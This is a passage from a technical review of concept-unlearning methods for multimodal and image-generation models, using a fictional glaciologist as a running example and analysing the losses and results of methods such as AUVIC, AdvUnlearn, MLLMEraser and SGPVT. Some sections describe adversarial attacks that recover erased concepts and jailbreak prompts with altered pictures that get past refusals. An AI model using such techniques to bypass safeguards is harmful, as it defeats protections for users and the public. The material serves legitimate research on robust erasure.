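The proof adds the bounds on the separate dot products, which works because the two vectors differ by exactly $C_T w_T$, a sum of target concepts with non-negative weights. For the airliner with a target weight of 0.5, an alignment $\alpha$ of 0.8 and an overlap $\eta$ of 0.1, the score for "airplane" falls by at least 0.4 and the score for an unrelated query moves by at most 0.05.

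A third bound limits what remains. If $p_T$ has a dot product of at most $\beta$ in size with every other concept, and $r$ has length at most $\epsilon$, then

$$|p_T\cdot\tilde h| \;\leq\; \beta\,\|w_R\|_1 + \epsilon.$$

If the other weights add up to 0.5, $\beta = 0.1$ and the residual has length 0.5, the remaining score could be as high as 0.55, more than the 0.4 that the edit is sure to remove. A short list of words may well leave a residual of that size. The problem would be worse for a face, because "woman", "parka" and "ice" fit thousands of people, and most of what distinguishes Marrow from the rest would be in $r$.

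The theorem covers the vector $\tilde h$, which someone could compute by hand for one picture, but it does not cover the encoder after fine-tuning. Training only brings the encoder's output closer to a destination on the pictures in the forget set, and the proof does not cover how close it gets or what happens to new pictures of airplanes. Training also uses a different destination, $\tilde z$, which drops the residual that $\tilde h$ keeps. ICED's actual training is therefore less selective than the theorem suggests, but for a face it might remove more of the identity. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that every trace of the concept is gone.

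Decomposing a picture into concepts doesn't by itself imply removing any of them. Jin, Han and Kim (2026), in *Which Concepts to Forget and How to Refuse?*, use concepts to decide when a multimodal model should refuse to answer. Their method, CORE, leaves the encoder, the original projector and the language model unchanged. Small added modules score a picture and a question against lists of concepts, and others compute a correction $\Delta$ to the projected features that leads the language model to refuse. The language model receives

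$$\mathrm{Projector}(\mathrm{Encoder}(x)) + s\,\Delta,$$

where $s$ lies between 0 and 1 and increases with the input's similarity to something on the forget list. After 16 successive removal tasks, the model gave a suitable refusal for 90.7% of the forgotten material and still answered 88.0% of other questions. The scaling is essential: in an ablation, leaving it out reduced the share of other questions answered from 92.9% to 7.7%. CORE moves the target's features only on their way into the language model, and it has to recognise the target each time in order to do so.

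## How adversarial perturbations isolate the target concept

Before AUVIC applies its loss to the model's words, a second network called the generator slightly alters the pixels of each training picture so that the model responds more strongly to the target. Training then adjusts the encoder until the model stops naming the target even in the altered picture. Chen and colleagues argue that this produces a strong training signal and confines the forgetting to the target.

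### One training round

Suppose the training set includes a photograph of Tilda Marrow standing beside another glacier presenter. One round of training then has six steps:

1. A frozen CLIP encoder turns the photograph $x$ into a feature vector $h$.
2. The generator, a stack of three linear layers, turns $h$ into a pixel change $\delta$, with one number for every colour value of every pixel. A tanh function and a scaling factor keep each number between −8/255 and 8/255.
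3. Adding $\delta$ to the photograph gives the altered picture $x'$.
4. A program varies the question by rephrasing it or by adding a greeting or some distracting context, and then puts the target's name in front. The result might be "Tilda Marrow. Good morning! Who can you see in this picture?"
5. LLaVA-1.5 processes the altered picture and the question, and its scores for the relevant names determine the loss.
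6. One update changes the generator to increase the loss, with the model fixed. Another changes the model's vision adapters to reduce it, with the generator fixed.

On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a pixel value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, a change a person would hardly notice. The rank-32 adapters add about 11 million trainable parameters to the encoder's attention and feed-forward layers.

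Putting the name before the question makes the model more likely to output that name, which leaves more for training to suppress. The encoder never receives the question, so its adapters cannot learn to react only when the question contains the name. They can only change the picture's features. Adding the name might help with yes/no questions, which also contain it. But a language model may repeat a name simply because it has just read it, and the encoder then has to compensate for an effect of the text.

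### The objective

Let $\theta$ stand for the adapters' weights and $\phi$ for the generator's. The whole procedure is a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{preserve}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistent}}\big]$$

The forgetting and preservation terms are binary cross-entropies, the usual loss for yes-or-no predictions. Let $z_t(x')$ be the model's highest score for any token in the target's name when it receives the altered picture, and $z_c(x')$ the same for a related concept $c$. With a label of 0 for the target and 1 for the names to keep, the three terms are

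$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \log\big(1+e^{z_t(x')}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{preserve}} = \sum_{c} g_c \log\big(1+e^{-z_c(x')}\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistent}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x')\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The weights $g_c$ concentrate the protection on a changing selection of concepts close to the target.

Unlike gradient ascent, the forgetting term has a natural stopping point. Its slope with respect to the score $z_t$ is $1/(1+e^{-z_t})$, which falls from 0.98 at a score of 4 to 0.05 at −3, so the term has little effect once the name's score is low.

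However, the forgetting loss depends on the raw score, while the model's answer depends on differences between scores. Suppose "Marrow" has a score of 3, "woman" has a score of 1 and no other word matters. The model outputs "Marrow" with a probability of 88%. If training lowers both scores by 5, the forgetting loss falls from 3.05 to 0.13, but the probability stays at 88%. The preservation term discourages this shortcut by penalising low scores for the related names.

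Taking the highest score among a name's tokens also makes the forgetting term stricter than the preservation term. The forgetting term requires a low score for every token of "Tilda Marrow", while the preservation term for Joe Biden requires a high score for only one token, which could be "Joe".

The consistency term, which Chen and colleagues describe as a way to keep the model's language stable and fluent, compares the edited model's answers to the altered and unaltered pictures. It doesn't use the original model's answers, so it is zero for any model that gives the same answer to both pictures, even if that answer is nonsense.

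The divergence term may still be useful because it can carry the forgetting over to ordinary photographs. The forgetting term applies only to altered pictures, which nobody will send to the finished model. Suppose the model names Marrow with a probability of 5% in the altered picture and 80% in the unaltered one. The divergence, counting only whether the model names her, is then 1.34, and it falls to zero when both probabilities are 5%. It would also be zero if both were 80%, so the forgetting term is needed to make them converge on the lower value.

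### When the perturbation narrows the edit

Adversarial perturbations may isolate the target concept by strengthening the features that evoke it in the picture, so that the gradient acts mainly on those features. We can test this explanation with the simple linear model used earlier to explain collateral damage, in which a forgetting step subtracts a multiple $a$ of the training picture's features from one shared set of weights.

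Suppose the feature vector has three coordinates: one for features Marrow and the other presenter share, one for features only Marrow has, and one for features only the other presenter has. Marrow's vector is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the other presenter's is (0.8, 0, 0.6). A perturbation can add 0.8 to one coordinate of Marrow's picture before the step. The table shows how much each person's score on their unaltered picture falls as a result.

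| Picture used for the step | Marrow's score falls by | Presenter's score falls by | Presenter's fall as a share of Marrow's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1.00$a$ | 0.64$a$ | 64% |
| With more of what only Marrow has (0.8, 1.4, 0) | 1.48$a$ | 0.64$a$ | 43% |
| With more of what they share (1.6, 0.6, 0) | 1.64$a$ | 1.28$a$ | 78% |

A perturbation can therefore narrow or widen the edit. Both perturbations raise Marrow's score, and in this example they raise it equally if the model gives the two coordinates equal weight. If the model names Marrow partly because of the red parka and the ice, the easiest way to raise her score may be to strengthen those features, which would make the edit more likely to affect the other presenter. AUVIC trains an encoder, not a single set of weights, but the same question arises. The perturbation has to evoke the target more strongly than it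 evokes people like her.

### What the generator's loss rewards

In the formula, the generator maximises the whole sum, but Chen and colleagues describe only the first part, activating the target. Maximising the preservation term also means lowering the scores of the related names, and maximising the consistency term means changing the model's answer, no matter how.

The effect on the preservation term is partly helpful. Let $w_t$ and $w_c$ be the weights with which the model scores the two names, and leave out the consistency term. With one related concept and $\lambda g_c = 1$, the generator gains most by moving the features in the direction

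$$\sigma(z_t)\,w_t - \sigma(-z_c)\,w_c,$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Suppose $w_t = (1, 1, 0)$ and $w_c = (1, 0, 1)$, and that the presenter's score stays at 2 while training drives Marrow's down.

| Marrow's score | Direction that increases the sum fastest | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (0.76, 0.88, −0.12) | Evokes Marrow, largely through shared features |
| −2 | (0, 0.12, −0.12) | Separates Marrow from the presenter |
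| −4 | (−0.10, 0.02, −0.12) | Hides the presenter |

In the middle row, the shared features cancel out and the perturbation does what the isolation argument requires. At the start it mostly doesn't, and once the forgetting has worked, the generator raises its objective more by hiding the presenter than by evoking Marrow. Training on those late pictures should make the model better at naming the presenter under difficult conditions, but it adds little to the forgetting. If the generator maximises only $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$, as the description suggests, it no longer gains by hiding the presenter, but the shared features no longer cancel out either. Comparing the two versions would show how much each effect matters.

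A more basic problem is that the preservation term sums over all the selected related concepts for every picture, including those that do not appear in it. For the photograph of Marrow with the presenter, making the presenter's name more likely is right. If the selection also includes a footballer, the same term makes the footballer's name more likely, even though the footballer is not in the picture. On a portrait of Marrow alone, a model could reduce both main terms by calling her by the presenter's name. Nothing in the objective penalises this, since the consistency term is satisfied if the model makes the same mistake on the unaltered portrait. Restricting the sum to people who are present would fix the problem, and an implementation may do this, but the published objective does not.

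The generator's size is also puzzling. Chen and colleagues call it lightweight and give it a hidden width of 1,024. A colour picture of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 values, so a dense final layer needs

$$1{,}024 \times 338{,}688 \approx 347\text{ million}$$

weights. That is more than the whole CLIP encoder and about thirty times as many as the adapters. Such a network would still fit on the three RTX 4090 graphics cards that they used, but "lightweight" is a strange word for it. A generator that produced an 84 by 84 pattern and enlarged it would need only about 22 million weights in that layer. Chen and colleagues do not describe an enlarging step.

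In the last layer, before the tanh function, each perturbation is a weighted sum of the same 1,024 pixel patterns plus a constant one, and the photograph affects only the weights. The generator also receives a single feature vector for the entire photograph, which may contain little information about where Marrow is. It could therefore learn a pattern that makes the model name her in almost any photograph. Training the encoder on such pictures might mainly teach it to ignore the pattern, with less effect on how it represents her face. Alternating the updates makes this less likely to last, because the generator has to find something new each time. Adding the generator's perturbations to photographs without Marrow and counting how often the original model names her would test this directly. Chen and colleagues don't report such a test, although in their ablation, removing the perturbations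 worsened both forgetting and retention.

### Adversarial prompts in image generation

Adversarial training was first used in concept removal to defend against attacks, not to make the edit narrower. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied the image generator Stable Diffusion v1.4 in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. ESD, a standard erasure method, had trained the model not to draw nudity, but an attack using small prompt changes brought nudity back in 73.24% of cases.

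Their method, AdvUnlearn, includes a search for such prompts in the training:

$$\min_\theta\; \ell_{\text{unlearn}}(\theta, c^*) \quad\text{where}\quad c^* = \arg\min_{c'}\; \ell_{\text{attack}}(\theta, c').$$

The attack loss is small when the edited model responds to the altered prompt $c'$ the way the original model responds to the target concept. The unlearning loss combines an erasure term with a penalty for changing the model's responses to 243 ordinary prompts. Unlike AUVIC's formula, this method uses separate losses for attack and unlearning, so damaging what the model should keep does not lower the attack loss.

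The nudity results show the effect of adversarial training without that penalty. FID measures how far the generated pictures are from real ones overall, and lower is better.

| Training | Part of the model changed | Attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | Denoising network | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial prompts | Denoising network | 43.48% | 26.48 |
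| The same with the penalty | Denoising network | 64.79% | 19.88 |
| The same with the penalty | Text encoder | 21.13% | 19.34 |

Adding the adversarial prompts made the concept harder to recover but made ordinary pictures much worse. With the penalty, the model recovered most of the picture quality but lost most of the added robustness. Only moving the edit to the text encoder improved both robustness and picture quality. This is evidence that adversarial examples don't isolate a concept by themselves, because they made the erasure broader and the penalty was needed to limit the damage.

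Later work explains some of the difficulty. In *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) asked whether the adversarial inputs still represent the target concept. An exact search would have to average over many random noise patterns at every step, so existing methods approximate it with a single pattern. AdvUnlearn draws a new pattern at each step, while R.A.C.E. keeps the one it draws at the start.

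Yin and colleagues ran ten-step searches on partly erased models and used CLIP to score how well the pictures matched the target. The average score over three concepts was 26.2 with ten samples per step, 25.0 with one new sample per step, and 23.8 with a single sample throughout. The searches with fewer samples found inputs that lowered the adversarial loss but drifted away from the concept.

S-GRACE adds a term that keeps the adversarial input close in meaning to the target's name, which raised the single-sample score to 24.7. CLIP is used to compute both the term and the score, so the improvement is partly circular. The effect on the finished model is better evidence because it was measured with a separate nudity detector. An attack on the edited model succeeded in 73.94% of cases without the term, 12.68% with the term at its chosen strength, and 37.32% with the term five times as strong.

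AUVIC's generator also searches with little compute, producing each perturbation in a single pass. Its loss has no term that keeps the altered picture close to the target in meaning, and a small limit on pixel changes doesn't ensure this either. The experiments that altered text inputs to an image generator show that a higher score for the target doesn't guarantee a better example of it, though the drift in meaning might be larger or smaller for photographs.

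When Yin and colleagues doubled the number of adversarial inputs from 8 to 16, attack success fell only from 12.68% to 11.97%, while FID worsened from 15.01 to 15.96. They explain that the extra inputs cover more of the target concept but also distort more unrelated content.

*AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) deliberately targets a whole family of related words. After ESD removed "nudity", the model's response to "naked" changed a good deal, but its responses to "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" changed much less. AEGIS therefore searches for a point near the centre of this family and trains the model to move away from it. In a preliminary test, adding this search to AdvUnlearn cut attack success from 64.79% to 5.63%. The 64.79% figure matches the version of AdvUnlearn that edits the denoising network, which was much weaker than the version that edits the text encoder.

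AEGIS also keeps retention out of the inner search:

$$\min_\theta\Big[\max_{\tilde c}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{erase}}(\theta,\tilde c) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2\Big].$$

Here $\tilde c$ is the erasure target and $\theta_0$ contains the original weights. The second term doesn't depend on $\tilde c$, so the search cannot increase the sum by harming retained concepts.

A broad search is desirable for removing nudity, because the model should not produce the same pictures when prompted with "naked" or "erotic". A person has no such synonyms, and Marrow's nearest neighbours in feature space are other people, so a search that covers the whole neighbourhood would remove them too. The success of adversarial training in image generation is therefore better evidence that AUVIC can remove its target than that it can spare similar people.

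Work from late 2026 has moved beyond prompts. *VisualErase* (2026) argues that suppressing particular words is not enough, since the TINA+ method can recover erased concepts from an image generator without text. In *Unlearning at the Starting Line*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) search for starting noise that makes the generator produce the target concept again, then use that noise in the unlearning process. They apply this to two fast generators, SD-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo.

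Each extension defends against a kind of attack that earlier training did not cover. Against AdvUnlearn, an attack that changed words succeeded on Van Gogh's style 2% of the time, while another attack that could choose any point in the continuous space of token vectors succeeded 28% of the time. AUVIC trains only on perturbations from one generator, limited to 8/255 per pixel value, so resistance to those would not imply resistance to others.

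### Altered pictures that reveal a refusal direction

*MLLMEraser* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses adversarial pictures without training the model on them. It adds a vector to the model's hidden states while the model is answering and leaves the weights unchanged. The vector makes the model refuse questions about the people it is meant to forget.

To find the vector, Ding and colleagues compare two groups of inputs. One combines harmful requests that the model refuses with ordinary pictures. The other combines jailbreak prompts, which get past the model's refusals, with pictures altered to make harmful answers more likely. They compute each altered picture separately by repeatedly changing its pixels a small step in the direction that makes the harmful answer likelier and then bringing it back within a fixed distance of the original. If $\bar h_{\text{refuse}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{comply}}$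 are the average hidden states for the two groups, the erasure direction is

$$d = \bar h_{\text{refuse}} - \bar h_{\text{comply}}.$$

Nothing in this calculation involves Marrow. The direction represents refusal in general, and it would be the same whoever the model was supposed to forget. The selection has to come from a second component, a matrix that decides how much of $d$ to add for each input:

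$$\tilde h = h + \lambda\, W P h.$$

The matrix $P$ removes the directions that retained questions use, much like the null-space constraint in contrastive visual forgetting. Ding and colleagues then choose $W$ so that $WPh$ is close to $d$ for questions about the forgotten people. With only one forgotten example, whose hidden state becomes $u$ after multiplication by $P$, the solution is simple:

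$$WPh = \frac{u\cdot Ph}{\|u\|^2+\gamma}\; d,$$

where $\gamma$ is a small constant that keeps the matrix from growing too large. If a new photograph of Marrow overlaps only half as much with $u$ as the original did, it receives half the push toward refusal.

Tests on Qwen2.5-VL-7B separate the effects of the two components. The figures show accuracy on multiple-choice questions from MLLMU-Bench, with 5% of the benchmark's fictional people marked for forgetting. The second column shows accuracy with rephrased questions and transformed pictures of the same people.

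| Version | Forgotten people | The same people, altered questions and pictures | Retained people | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.2% | 68.8% | 66.2% | 78.3% |
| Direction from text alone | 48.4% | 65.6% | 65.7% | 78.1% |
| Direction added to every input | 15.2% | 7.2% | 13.3% | 4.1% |
| Full method | 19.2% | 38.4% | 65.9% | 78.3% |

Adding pictures to the text improves the direction. Accuracy on the forgotten people fell by 48 points with both, compared with 19 with text alone. But when Ding and colleagues added the direction to every input, the model became nearly useless for everyone, not just the forgotten people. The method's precision comes entirely from the matrix that selects when to apply the direction. This matrix is less effective on altered inputs, where accuracy was 7.2% when the direction always applied and 38.4% when the matrix controlled it. The matrix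 seems to have missed or underestimated many of these inputs.

MLLMEraser adds only about a second of computing time per ten questions. Removing the added component restores the original model, as with a separate low-rank adapter. MLLMEraser supports a narrower conclusion about isolating concepts than AUVIC argues for. Adversarial pictures can help locate a behaviour such as refusal, but something else has to determine which people it applies to.

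### Noise that hides the target

A perturbation can also weaken the target's signal, as AIM's optimised perturbation does. Sarwar and colleagues describe altering pictures before training so that a future model learns less from them. This could protect Marrow's new photographs, but it could not remove what a model has already learned.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Noise Guided In-Context Distillation for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, use noise that requires no optimisation at all. Their method, VGID, asks the original model about a forgotten person, but it spoils the picture and adds an instruction not to reveal information about that person. The resulting probabilities serve as the teacher. A copy of the model, the student, receives the proper picture and the plain question, and training makes its probabilities match the teacher's:

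$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{noisy}}, \text{instruction}+q)\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(\cdot \mid x, q)\big).$$

For retained people, the student matches the original model's response to the unaltered input, whereas AUVIC's consistency term does not compare against the original model.

The student learns to respond as if the person were not clearly visible and it had been instructed to be discreet. This gives training a target response, which a plain forgetting loss lacks, and nobody has to write the replacement answers.

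Chen, He and colleagues compared several ways of corrupting the image on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The figures are ROUGE-L scores, which measure, from 0 to 1, how much a free-form answer overlaps with the correct one.

| Picture given to the teacher | Forgotten people | Retained people |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.571 | 0.496 |
| Mild added noise ($\sigma = 0.2$) | 0.561 | 0.491 |
| Strong added noise ($\sigma = 0.8$) | 0.409 | 0.460 |
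| Plain white picture | 0.420 | 0.417 |
| Picture of pure random noise | 0.200 | 0.441 |

The most effective "perturbation" replaces the entire photograph, so it removes all information about the person's face instead of singling out the target's features. A white picture also removes everything, yet it worked only about as well as strong added noise. The difference must come from how the original model answers questions about blank and noisy pictures, since the student copies those answers. The choice of perturbation hardly affected results on multiple-choice questions, where accuracy on forgotten people was between 35.0% and 38.3% for every version.

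The selectivity in VGID therefore comes from the forget and retain sets. VGID was fairly selective on LLaVA-1.5-7B but not on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. On Qwen, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 63.3% to 50.0% for the forgotten people and fell further, from 66.5% to 43.7%, for the retained people. On fill-in-the-blank questions, the retained people's score dropped from 16.2% to 1.0%, while the forgotten people's stayed at 10.4%.

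Nobody seems to have compared these uses of perturbation under the same conditions. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a shared framework for testing unlearning in multimodal models, includes VGID and MMUNLEARNER but not AUVIC or MLLMEraser.

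## How related concepts are protected

The surest way to protect a concept is to put it in the retain set. Doing so kept the basketball court almost intact when an image generator unlearned a football field. But nobody can list all the people who would need this protection. To remove only Tilda Marrow, a developer would need photographs of everyone the model represents similarly, including people the developer has never heard of. Li, Zhang and colleagues call such manual curation "fundamentally infeasible".

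If the developer already has a large pool of retained examples, a program can identify which ones to prioritize. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026), which deals with text models, measures how close each retained example is to the forget set in the model's representation space. Performance drops most on the closest examples, so the method samples them more often during training. This makes better use of the pool but doesn't protect concepts outside it.

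### AUVIC's list of names

AUVIC starts from a list of public figures that GPT generates, and chooses a few of them as anchors in each round of training:

1. For each name, it averages the embeddings of the name's tokens. These are the vectors that the language model looks up for each token before it takes any context into account.
2. It computes the cosine similarity $s_i$ between this average and the same average for the target's name.
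3. It adds a random number $\xi_i$ from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail.
4. It protects the $m$ names with the highest totals.

A softmax with temperature $\tau$ also turns the totals into the weights $g_i$ of the preservation loss:

$$g_i = \frac{e^{(s_i+\xi_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(s_j+\xi_j)/\tau}}$$

Chen and colleagues do not give the length of the list, the number of anchors or the temperature. The following example uses Donald Trump as the target, a list of four names, $m = 2$ anchors and a temperature of $\tau = 1$. The similarities are invented, but two two-token names would have a similarity of 0.5 if they shared one token and their embeddings were otherwise orthogonal.

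| Name | Similarity | Noise in one round | Total | Weight | Chance of protection in any round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivanka Trump | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 57% |
| Donald Glover | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 57% |
| Joe Biden | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.54 | 45% |
| Boris Johnson | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 41% |

In this round AUVIC protects Biden and Ivanka Trump. The last column shows that the choice is close to random, because standard Gumbel noise has a standard deviation of 1.28 while the similarities differ by only 0.4. Lowering the temperature doesn't make it less random, because dividing all the totals by the same number doesn't change their order.

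An implementation might divide the similarities by the temperature before adding the noise, as is usual with this technique. With $\tau = 0.1$, the chance of protection would then be 95% for Ivanka Trump and Donald Glover, 7% for Biden and 3% for Johnson. This would be worse, because Biden and Johnson are the two people whom gradient ascent harmed most in Chen and colleagues' experiment, and Glover is an actor who looks nothing like Donald Trump.

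### Similar names and similar faces

Chen and colleagues attribute collateral damage to visual similarity, but AUVIC chooses its anchors without using any images of faces. The embedding of "Donald" is the same whether the next word is "Trump" or "Duck". Giving names some weight may be justified, because the damage can depend on the similarity of both the names and the pictures. But the relevant vectors would be those the model uses to produce a name, and a shared first name should do little harm if the pictures differ.

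AUVIC could easily compare faces instead. Its generator already uses a frozen CLIP encoder, so a few photographs for each name would be enough to rank the list by visual similarity. *SPACE* (2026) shows one way to find such photographs, although it uses them to make a model forget a target whose own pictures are no longer available. It starts from a written description of the target and retrieves related pictures from a public collection. In tests on 120 targets, with three models and six kinds of concept, it made the models forget more than an earlier method, ISPF, did in all 18 combinations of model and concept type, and it preserved neighbouring concepts better in 16.

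The list itself is a bigger problem for private individuals. GPT might include another well-known glaciologist in a list of public figures, but not Marrow's sister or a neighbour with a similar face.

In the test with Trump, removing the Gumbel sampling lowered correct recognition of other people from 83.17% to 64.57% and forgetting from 93.64% to 89.14%. Chen and colleagues do not specify what replaced it. If the replacement always protected the same few closest names, the result suggests that most of the benefit comes from the noise, which spreads the protection over many people instead of concentrating it on those with the most similar names.

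### Searching for the concept that suffers most

Directly measuring how much removing one concept damages others avoids having to guess which kind of similarity matters. Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024) did this for image generation in *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*. Earlier methods typically protected a neutral prompt, such as "a photo" or an empty string, on the assumption that this would keep the rest of the model stable.

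Bui and colleagues erased "nudity" and "garbage truck" from separate copies of Stable Diffusion v1.4, then compared 200 pictures per concept from before and after. Erasing "nudity" mostly damaged "women", "men" and "person", while erasing "garbage truck" damaged "boat", "car" and "bus". Pictures from neutral prompts hardly changed in either case, so protecting those prompts achieves little. Protecting "road" while erasing "garbage truck" preserved other concepts better than protecting a neutral prompt did.

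Their method looks for the most damaged concept at every training step. Let $\epsilon_\theta(c)$ be the original model's prediction of the noise in a picture, given the prompt $c$, and $\epsilon_{\theta'}(c)$ the edited model's. With $c_e$ for the concept to erase, $c_n$ for a neutral prompt and $c_a$ for the concept to protect, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta'}\max_{c_a}\; \|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta}(c_n)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_a)-\epsilon_{\theta}(c_a)\|^2.$$

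The search affects only the second term, which is largest for the concept whose predictions have changed most. The model update then reduces both terms, which erases the target and repairs that concept. The search may find a different concept in the next step.

Bui and colleagues search over a fixed vocabulary because, when they searched freely in the space of word vectors, the result soon drifted to a plain background in the colours of the erased object. They give every word a weight, which they adjust by gradient steps, and use the Gumbel-Softmax function to turn the weights into something close to a single word. This choice can respond to damage during training, but only after damage has occurred, because the second term is zero for every word before the first update. AUVIC applies the same function to similarities that stay fixed during training, so its choice of anchors cannot respond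 to the damage.

The main test on objects erased five of ten classes at once and measured how often a classifier recognised the intended object in pictures of the other five. The figures are averages over four choices of which five classes to erase.

| Method | Erased objects no longer recognised | Kept objects still recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.0% | 78.0% |
| UCE | 100% | 23.4% |
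| ESD | 95.5% | 41.2% |
| Concept Ablation | 98.4% | 44.2% |
| Adversarial preservation | 98.6% | 55.2% |

The 11-point improvement over Concept Ablation did not weaken forgetting, but the model still lost 23 points on the objects it was supposed to keep. These objects include churches, golf balls and parachutes, so the test mostly measures general damage and provides little evidence about closely related concepts. The advantage disappeared for artists' styles, where UCE preserved the other artists slightly better, with a CLIP score of 30.89 against 30.13, but removed the target styles less completely.

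A search for the most damaged concept also tends to find the target's synonyms. After "nudity" is erased, "naked" should change more than almost anything else. Protecting it would undo the erasure, so a developer has to keep such words out of the vocabulary. The method would also take more work in a model that answers questions. A developer can take candidates directly from an image generator's vocabulary, because a word is enough to produce a concept, but needs a person's photograph to measure whether a multimodal language model still recognises them.

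### Inventing the neighbours

Li, Zhang and colleagues don't need a list of related concepts because they make artificial neighbours from pictures of the target. Their method, SGPVT, trains on these "self-generated proximal visual tokens" and needs five to seven pictures of the target and 100 pictures of unrelated things.

The method begins by finding the visual tokens that matter for the target. It computes how strongly the target's name attends to each token,

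$$\alpha_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $q$ is the query vector for the name, $k_i$ the key vector of token $i$ and $d$ their length in numbers. It then selects the tokens with the highest scores. In several of the experiments this was 20% of them, or about 115 of LLaVA-1.5's 576. For a portrait of Marrow, they should mostly cover her face, and the parka and the ice would stay as they are.

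SGPVT next chooses how similar the artificial neighbour should be to the target. The lower limit $s_{\min}$ is the average cosine similarity between the target and the 100 unrelated pictures. At training step $t$ the similarity is

$$s_t = \frac{1+s_{\min}}{2} + \frac{1-s_{\min}}{2}\,(1-2\epsilon)\cos\frac{2\pi t}{T},$$

with a period $T$ of 20 steps and $\epsilon = 0.05$. If $s_{\min}$ is 0.4, the similarity starts at 0.97, falls to 0.43 after ten steps and returns to 0.97 after twenty. This is the reverse of Li, Zhang and colleagues' description, in which training begins at the lower limit and moves progressively closer to the target.

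To produce a token with the chosen similarity, SGPVT rotates the original token $v$ by the angle $\theta = \arccos s_t$. It draws a random vector $r$, removes the part that points along $v$, and combines what remains with $v$:

$$\hat v = \frac{v}{\|v\|},\qquad n = r-(r\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v,\qquad \tilde v = \|v\|\left(\hat v\cos\theta + \frac{n}{\|n\|}\sin\theta\right).$$

Suppose $v = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and the similarity should be 0.8. Then $\hat v = (0.6, 0.8)$, $\cos\theta = 0.8$ and $\sin\theta = 0.6$. If the random vector is $(1, 0)$, then $n = (0.64, -0.48)$, which becomes $(0.8, -0.6)$ when scaled to length 1. The new token is

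$$\tilde v = 5\,\big(0.8\,(0.6, 0.8) + 0.6\,(0.8, -0.6)\big) = (4.8,\, 1.4).$$

Its length is still 5, and its cosine with the original is $(3\times4.8 + 4\times1.4)/25 = 0.8$, as intended.

The paper's formula has $\|\hat v\|$ where this version has $\|v\|$. Since $\hat v$ has length 1 by definition, the printed formula rescales every token to length 1. This may be only a misprint, but it affects the next step, which adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every number in the token. For a token of 4,096 numbers, the noise has a length of about 0.64. On a token of length 1, this would reduce a similarity of 0.7 to 0.59, a larger change than the minimal one Li, Zhang and colleagues intend.

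Finally, training combines gradient ascent on the real pictures with a KL divergence on the artificial ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid V, q)\big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{original}}(\cdot\mid \tilde V, q)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid \tilde V, q)\big)$$

Here $V$ contains the target's visual tokens, $\tilde V$ is the version with rotated tokens, $q$ is the question, and $y$ is the correct answer. The model learns to stop naming Marrow when shown her photograph, but to respond to the rotated versions exactly as the original model did.

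### Where the artificial neighbours lie

An artificial neighbour can be as similar to the target as a real one, but it differs from the target in a random direction. Suppose that Biden's features have a cosine of 0.7 with Trump's, and that SGPVT rotates Trump's features until their cosine with the originals is also 0.7. In a space of thousands of dimensions, the random direction will be almost at right angles to the direction in which Biden differs from Trump. The cosine between Biden and the artificial neighbour is therefore about $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$, so the artificial neighbour is further from Biden than Trump is.

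The method could still help by making the forgetting narrower. If the model learns to change its answer only when the features are very close to Trump's, this protects people whose features are further away in any direction. But the same training can also work against the forgetting. At a similarity of 0.97, the original model probably still recognises Trump in the rotated tokens, in which case the KL term trains the edited model to name him. The edited model could then be more likely to name him in slightly unusual photographs, where he should stay forgotten.

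### What SGPVT gained

Li, Zhang and colleagues compared SGPVT with plain gradient ascent, gradient ascent with a KL penalty, NPO and FTTP. They tested the methods on related concepts that GPT-4 had listed and that were not used in training. In this table, "best baseline" means the baseline that best preserved those concepts.

| Target | Model | Related concepts, original | Best baseline | SGPVT | Target, same baseline | Target, SGPVT |
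|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 93.1% | 24.8% | 27.4% | 3.7% | 7.4% |
| Donald Trump | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 87.2% | 12.4% | 12.1% |
| Joe Biden | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 98.5% | 73.0% | 75.5% | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| Joe Biden | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 99.5% | 51.8% | 56.1% | 10.0% | 8.0% |
| Harry Potter | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97.9% | 27.2% | 34.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Schnauzer | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 82.1% | 65.1% | 65.3% | 0% | 0% |
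| Schnauzer | InternVL3-8B | 98.9% | 51.8% | 52.9% | 0% | 0% |

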